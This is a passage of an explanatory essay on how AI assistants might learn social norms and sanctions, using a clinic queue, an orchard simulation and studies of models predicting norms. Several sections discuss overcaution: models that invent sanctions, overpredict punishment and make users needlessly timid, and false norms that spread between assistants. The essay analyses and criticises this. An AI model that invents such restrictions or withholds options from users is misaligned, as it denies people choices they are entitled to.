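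Truthfulness matters more here than whether the group's power increases. The researchers in Riyadh and the robot in the example both changed people's behaviour by changing what those people expected of others, and both changes could count as gains by Heitzig and Potham's measure. But if people later learned how they had been influenced, the men in the experiment would have no reason to take back their decisions, while the two people in the example would have good reason to stop trusting the robot.

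### Who may decide?

When a norm protects other people, they are usually entitled to waive it, but the user and her assistant are not. If the patients ahead of her agree to let her go first, doing so no longer breaks the norm, so an assistant trying to help her can ask them. Asking would often work better than any calculation of how a delay would affect them, and it leaves them the choice.

When a norm mainly restricts the user, she should decide whether to break it, because she will bear the sanction. The woman who might keep her place needs to know that she can, and how people are likely to react. An assistant that hid the option from her would be enforcing the custom. If it pressed her to keep her place, it would be risking her reputation for a cause she may not have chosen. Similarly, an assistant that applied for jobs on behalf of a wife who hadn't asked would be taking her husband's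 place as her guardian.

People disagree about whether a given norm protects people or holds them back. Those who defend restrictions on women often describe them as protection for women. A norm can also do both. Queueing protects the people in front but holds back the patient who feels faint and is too frightened to mention it. A world model can record who loses which options, but that record does not show whether the loss is fair. Asking the people whom a norm supposedly protects is a reasonable start, although some will have learned to say what others expect.

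Changing a norm affects people who never asked for an assistant, so it calls for more restraint than helping one user to ignore it. The researchers in Riyadh gave an accurate total for a group and did not reveal individual answers, which might have exposed dissenters to sanctions. That is probably near the limit of what an assistant should do on its own initiative. Even this isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide which fact to publish. If 87% of the men had opposed women's work and most of them had underestimated the opposition, the same honest procedure might have tightened the restriction.

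Designers cannot avoid the question by using an aggregate measure, because they choose the list of goals, the value of ξ and how heavily a delay counts. In the examples above, those choices determined whether the assistant unhooked the rope. Heitzig and Potham mention limiting the measure's influence by using it as a constraint. The assistant would serve its user, but only through actions that do not reduce the group's expected long-term power below its present level. This would rule out many of the harms the bystander suffered in the grid. It would also forbid an assistant to help end the custom at the clinic with nine men and one woman, because the group scores higher on the measure with the custom in place.

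## Can an assistant learn which actions are sanctioned, and how heavily?

The corrections so far assume that the assistant already knows the facts about norms, for example that the penalty for pushing in is 3 bits or that the clinic catches nine offenders in ten. A real assistant would have to learn these facts, most obviously from people's behaviour. The clinic examples and their figures are again invented.

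### Two clinics with the same queue

Suppose patients push in on 1% of visits at each of two clinics. At one clinic, 1% of patients want to be seen first, and all of them push in. At the other, half want to be seen first, but only 2% of those dare to push in. Someone who only watches the queue cannot tell the clinics apart.

The difference is large under Heitzig and Potham's measure because a patient's goal-attainment capability for being first is 1 at the first clinic and 0.02 at the second. If patients can always attain the other three goals, the measure is 2 bits at the first clinic and 1.585 bits at the second.

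The rate of pushing in is the share of patients who want to go first multiplied by the share of those who act on it. If 1% of patients push in, anywhere from 1% to 100% of those who want to go first could be acting on it. Channel capacity (2 bits) and effective empowerment across all patients (1.650 bits, if those who don't push in choose evenly among the other actions) are the same at both clinics, so the problem arises only for a measure meant to account for what holds people back.

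Four kinds of further evidence would help. The most direct comes from asking people what they want. About two of 200 patients at the first clinic would say they wanted to go first, compared with about 100 of 200 at the second. Some might hide the wish because they were ashamed of it. The assistant needs to know only how common the wish is, not whether its own user has it, so its objective can remain goal-agnostic.

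Watching for punishments is less conclusive. An angry crowd shows that a sanction exists, but not that it deters anyone. The people who push in at the first clinic may all have emergencies and ignore the shouting. The assistant also has few chances to see punishments when people usually follow the norm. In this example, there are only ten breaches in a thousand visits.

People's behaviour in private helps to distinguish fear of sanctions from moral objections. Suppose both clinics install a screen on which patients can secretly move themselves up the list. At the first clinic, the rate of queue-jumping would stay at 1%. At the second, it would rise towards 50% if patients had held back only because they feared other people's anger, but it would hardly change if they thought queue-jumping was unfair.

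Finally, enforcement might change. If the receptionist stopped rebuking people and twice as many of those who wanted to push in did so, the rate at the second clinic would rise from 1% to 2%. The rate at the first clinic could rise only if more people wanted to push in, because everyone who wants to already does. But by the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the 5% significance level requires about 2,300 visits before the change and as many after it. A clinic might have records of that many visits, but one patient's assistant would not.

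To learn how heavy the sanction is, an assistant needs to know how reliably people choose as well as how many are tempted. Suppose being first is worth 1 to the tempted patients at the second clinic, the other outcomes are worth nothing, and they choose in the Boltzmann-rational way described earlier. The 2% who dare then imply a penalty of about 1.28 if the patients' reliability β is 10, but about 2.40 if β is 2. The same behaviour could therefore come from more reliable people facing a mild sanction or less reliable people facing a severe one.

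### Learning rules from what people pass up

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that learn norms by watching others. The agents live in an orchard where eating apples earns a reward, and the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles, including cleaner and farmer.

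The learner starts with 68 possible rules. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

For each rule, the learner plans as if it were an agent who followed that rule, and works out how good each action would be. It then assumes that other agents choose better actions more often, again in the Boltzmann way. Whenever it sees someone act, it updates its belief in each rule separately by Bayes' rule:

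new belief in the rule ∝ P(action | rule) × old belief in the rule.

An agent is more likely to pass up the reward of a neighbour's apples if there is a rule against taking them, so seeing an agent walk around them raises the learner's belief in that rule. In the main experiment, the learner began to follow a rule once its belief was high enough, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a rule as learned when that belief reached 95%.

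The method infers norms but not goals. It avoids the problem of the two clinics because the learner already knows that everyone likes apples. Applying the method to the queue shows how much it depends on such knowledge. Suppose a learner starts with a 5% belief that there is a norm against pushing in, and that such a norm would reduce pushing in to a thirtieth of its usual rate. If the learner assumes that 30% of patients would push in without a norm, its belief rises to 95% after 17 patients in a row don't push in. If it assumes that only 1% would, it needs to see about 600.

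In the orchard, one learner watched three experienced agents who practised five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed, so the learner's average belief that the duty existed reached only 0.4.

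The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. The table shows its results when all five norms were in force.

| Share of the 300 steps completed | Real norms it had learned | Learned rules that were real norms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, about two in three of the learner's rules were not among the five. Some were harmless variants, such as a duty to clean at 40% dirt as well as at 30%. Others were accidental. For example, the learner acquired a rule against moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so nobody moved in those conditions.

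These experiments contained no sanctions. The experimenters themselves set how much breaking a rule counted against an action, so the learner discovered which rules existed but not how heavily anyone punished breaking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest, but do not test, adding punishments, which would be evidence of a norm as well as a reason to obey it.

### The same act from a different person

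*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctions, meaning approval and disapproval, encourages it. This pattern depends on the situation, on people's roles and identities, and on their culture, so a rule learned in one waiting room may be wrong in the next. A nurse who walks past the queue to the desk breaks no norm, even though the movement would look the same on camera as a patient pushing in.

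They borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about a traveller, Martha, who is stranded overnight in Dallas. She phones an old college friend, stays the night and helps herself to food from the fridge in the morning, but doesn't read her friend's diaries on the shelf. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where another old friend lives, she would have hesitated to call because she wouldn't know what he or his partner might think. Physical features alone don't explain why she treats the fridge differently from the diaries, or one phone call differently from the other.

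Leibo and colleagues also distinguish norms among strangers from what is appropriate among family and friends, which depends on the history of the people involved. If friends take turns paying for dinner, for instance, whether it is rude to let the other person pay depends on who paid last time. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of relationship-specific norms to people's dealings with AI. Such norms are the hardest for an assistant to learn from general data, since the relevant facts may be known only to the two people involved.

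*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) points out that sanctions also show bystanders what counts as acceptable, and that people often direct them at someone's role rather than at the individual. An assistant that saw the receptionist rebuke one patient could therefore learn something about how she would respond to another patient, but little about how she would respond to a nurse.

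### Do language models already know?

Heitzig and Potham include norms in their model of people's habits and expectations, and remark in passing that systems based on language models "already understand" these norms. If so, an assistant based on one could skip most of the observation, because written language records what people approve of.

There is good evidence that an assistant can learn everyday norms in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9, from 555 Americans of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models were each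 more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

That comparison favoured the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compares six models with 320 people who also estimated the norms, and the models still did better.

Models that learn norms from text can get them wrong. People rated reading in church at 6.43, probably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Different models also tended to err in the same direction, and their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. Checking one model's answer against another's therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

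The results are much weaker across cultures. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday scenarios. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's average rating. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did.

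The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Across societies, the average correlation between a model's estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped only a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, yet no model recovered the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with their answers.

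A model that underestimates the differences between societies makes opposite mistakes in strict and relaxed ones. Suppose people in a strict society rate some behaviour at −2, people in a relaxed one rate it at 0, and the worldwide average is −1. A model that halves the differences will estimate −1.5 and −0.5, so its user will be too bold in the strict society and too timid in the relaxed one. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a five-point range, which makes the advice more timid everywhere.

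### Who would react, and how?

An assistant may know that people disapprove of an action without knowing what they would do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, 2026) tested whether language models know how people would respond. The researchers collected 450 descriptions of norm violations and asked 871 Americans how the offender and various onlookers would feel, what the onlookers would do, and what they should do. Six language models answered the same questions.

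People expected reactions to depend heavily on who was watching:

| Onlooker | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models too often predicted punishment when people expected none, and agreed less with people as the onlooker became more distant. The three open models exaggerated gossip the most. When Rai and colleagues asked what onlookers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

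This matters for the clinic because the people in a queue are mostly strangers, though the size of the crowd matters too. Suppose each stranger has an independent 30% chance of objecting when someone pushes in, and a model estimates 60%. The model is badly wrong about a single onlooker. In a queue of ten, however, the true chance that at least one person objects is 97%, so the overestimate hardly changes the predicted chance that the patient will meet some objection. The model would still predict about six people objecting instead of three.

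The study has limits as a test of severity. At least three people judged each scenario, which is a small group to define the right answer. They predicted reactions rather than reporting ones they had seen, and Rai and colleagues suspect that people themselves expect more punishment than occurs. The questions distinguished gossip from confrontation but did not measure how much either would hurt the person targeted. None of the evaluations described here measured that harm, which a penalty in bits would have to represent.

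General knowledge is also little help with the habits of one small group, which a newcomer must learn from the group itself. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested whether language models can learn such habits. They placed six models in simulated group chats where the other members followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The other members reacted when the model broke the norm. Each model took part in 1,000 chats.

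After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected itself 84% of the time, while Mistral Medium 3.1, the weakest model, did so 58% of the time. Models responded to direct criticism 80% of the time but to mockery only 61%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm less often after seeing more examples of it. Every model tended to be too informal in groups that used formal address. Another language model played all the other group members and judged the results, so the chats may be easier or harder to interpret than real ones.

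The chats also leave out an important feature of assistance, which is that the user receives the criticism when an assistant learns by trial and error on their behalf. In the chats, the group criticised the model that made the mistake.

Heitzig and Potham's remark therefore holds best for average American opinion about common situations. It is least certain for other societies, the reactions of strangers and the customs of a particular group. Even for ordinary American norms, a model that predicts what people approve of would still need to estimate how heavily they would sanction a breach.

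### Missed sanctions and invented ones

An assistant can lead its user into trouble by missing a sanction, or keep her from something harmless by inventing one. In the clinic example, the discounted count from earlier measures both mistakes in bits. With the correct 3-bit sanction on pushing in, the patient has 1.644 bits. If the assistant misses that sanction, it credits her with 2 bits, which is 0.356 too many. If it gets that sanction right but wrongly believes that rebooking also carries a 3-bit sanction, it credits her with log₂ 2.25, or 1.170 bits, which is 0.474 too few.

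These figures measure errors in the score, not the harm those errors cause. A patient might lose her place at the clinic if the assistant fails to predict a sanction, but be unaffected if it predicts one that doesn't exist and she never wanted to rebook. Over many small decisions, though, an assistant that predicts disapproval everywhere would discourage people from asking questions, declining invitations or complaining about bad service.

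Standard accuracy scores can obscure which mistake a model tends to make. When Rai and colleagues tested predictions of strangers' reactions, Llama 4 Scout caught 96% of the reactions that people expected, but 31% of the reactions it predicted were not expected. Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 73%, but 20% of its predicted reactions were not expected. Their overall scores did not differ significantly. Yet an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout would warn its user too often, while one built on Claude Opus 4.5 would more often fail to warn her about a reaction she could have avoided. Rai and colleagues suggest that future work should weigh the two mistakes by their consequences.

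Invented norms are also harder to correct than missed ones. If the assistant misses a sanction, somebody may rebuke the user, and the assistant can learn from that. But when it invents one and the user avoids the action on its advice, it never sees that nobody would have minded. In the orchard, the share of false rules grew as the learner watched for longer.

False warnings could spread as well. Rai and colleagues worry that people who consult language models about how others will react may come to think their communities are harsher than they really are. If patients then keep quiet because an assistant told them to, other assistants will take their silence as evidence of a norm. Something similar happened in another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, where agents that began without norms learned from each other as they tried out possible rules, and came to agree on a set of norms,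 many of which served no purpose.

### When to ask the user

Asking is often cheaper than either mistake. Suppose a patient feels faint, and the assistant could ask the desk to see her early. This would be worth 1 to her, but people at this clinic look down on anyone who requests it. If she cares what they think, their disapproval would cost her 3. Otherwise it would cost her nothing. Let q be the assistant's estimate of the chance that she cares. The assistant has three choices:

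- go to the desk without asking her, worth 1 − 3q on average;
- do nothing, worth 0;
- ask her first and go only if she doesn't mind, worth 1 − q, less the cost of bothering her.

If bothering her counts as a loss of 0.1, asking is best when q is between 5% and 90%. Without asking, the assistant should act only if it is almost sure she wouldn't mind, and drop the idea only if it is fairly sure she would. The range narrows as the loss from interrupting her grows, and asking is never worthwhile if both the benefit and the possible sanction are trivial.

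The user is the best source on how much a rebuke would upset her, whether a scruple is her own, and whether a friend expects her to pay for dinner this time. But she may be wrong about what other people think, as most of the men in Riyadh were. To learn what others think, the assistant should ask the receptionist or, with the patient's permission, the people in the queue.

Saying "Are you sure? People will be annoyed" is itself a mild sanction, and the warning could be false if the assistant's model overestimates punishment. The assistant could instead say that it can ask the desk to see her early, that it doesn't know how the others would react, and that the choice is hers. If she has chest pains, the assistant should alert the desk at once, because even asking her would take too long.
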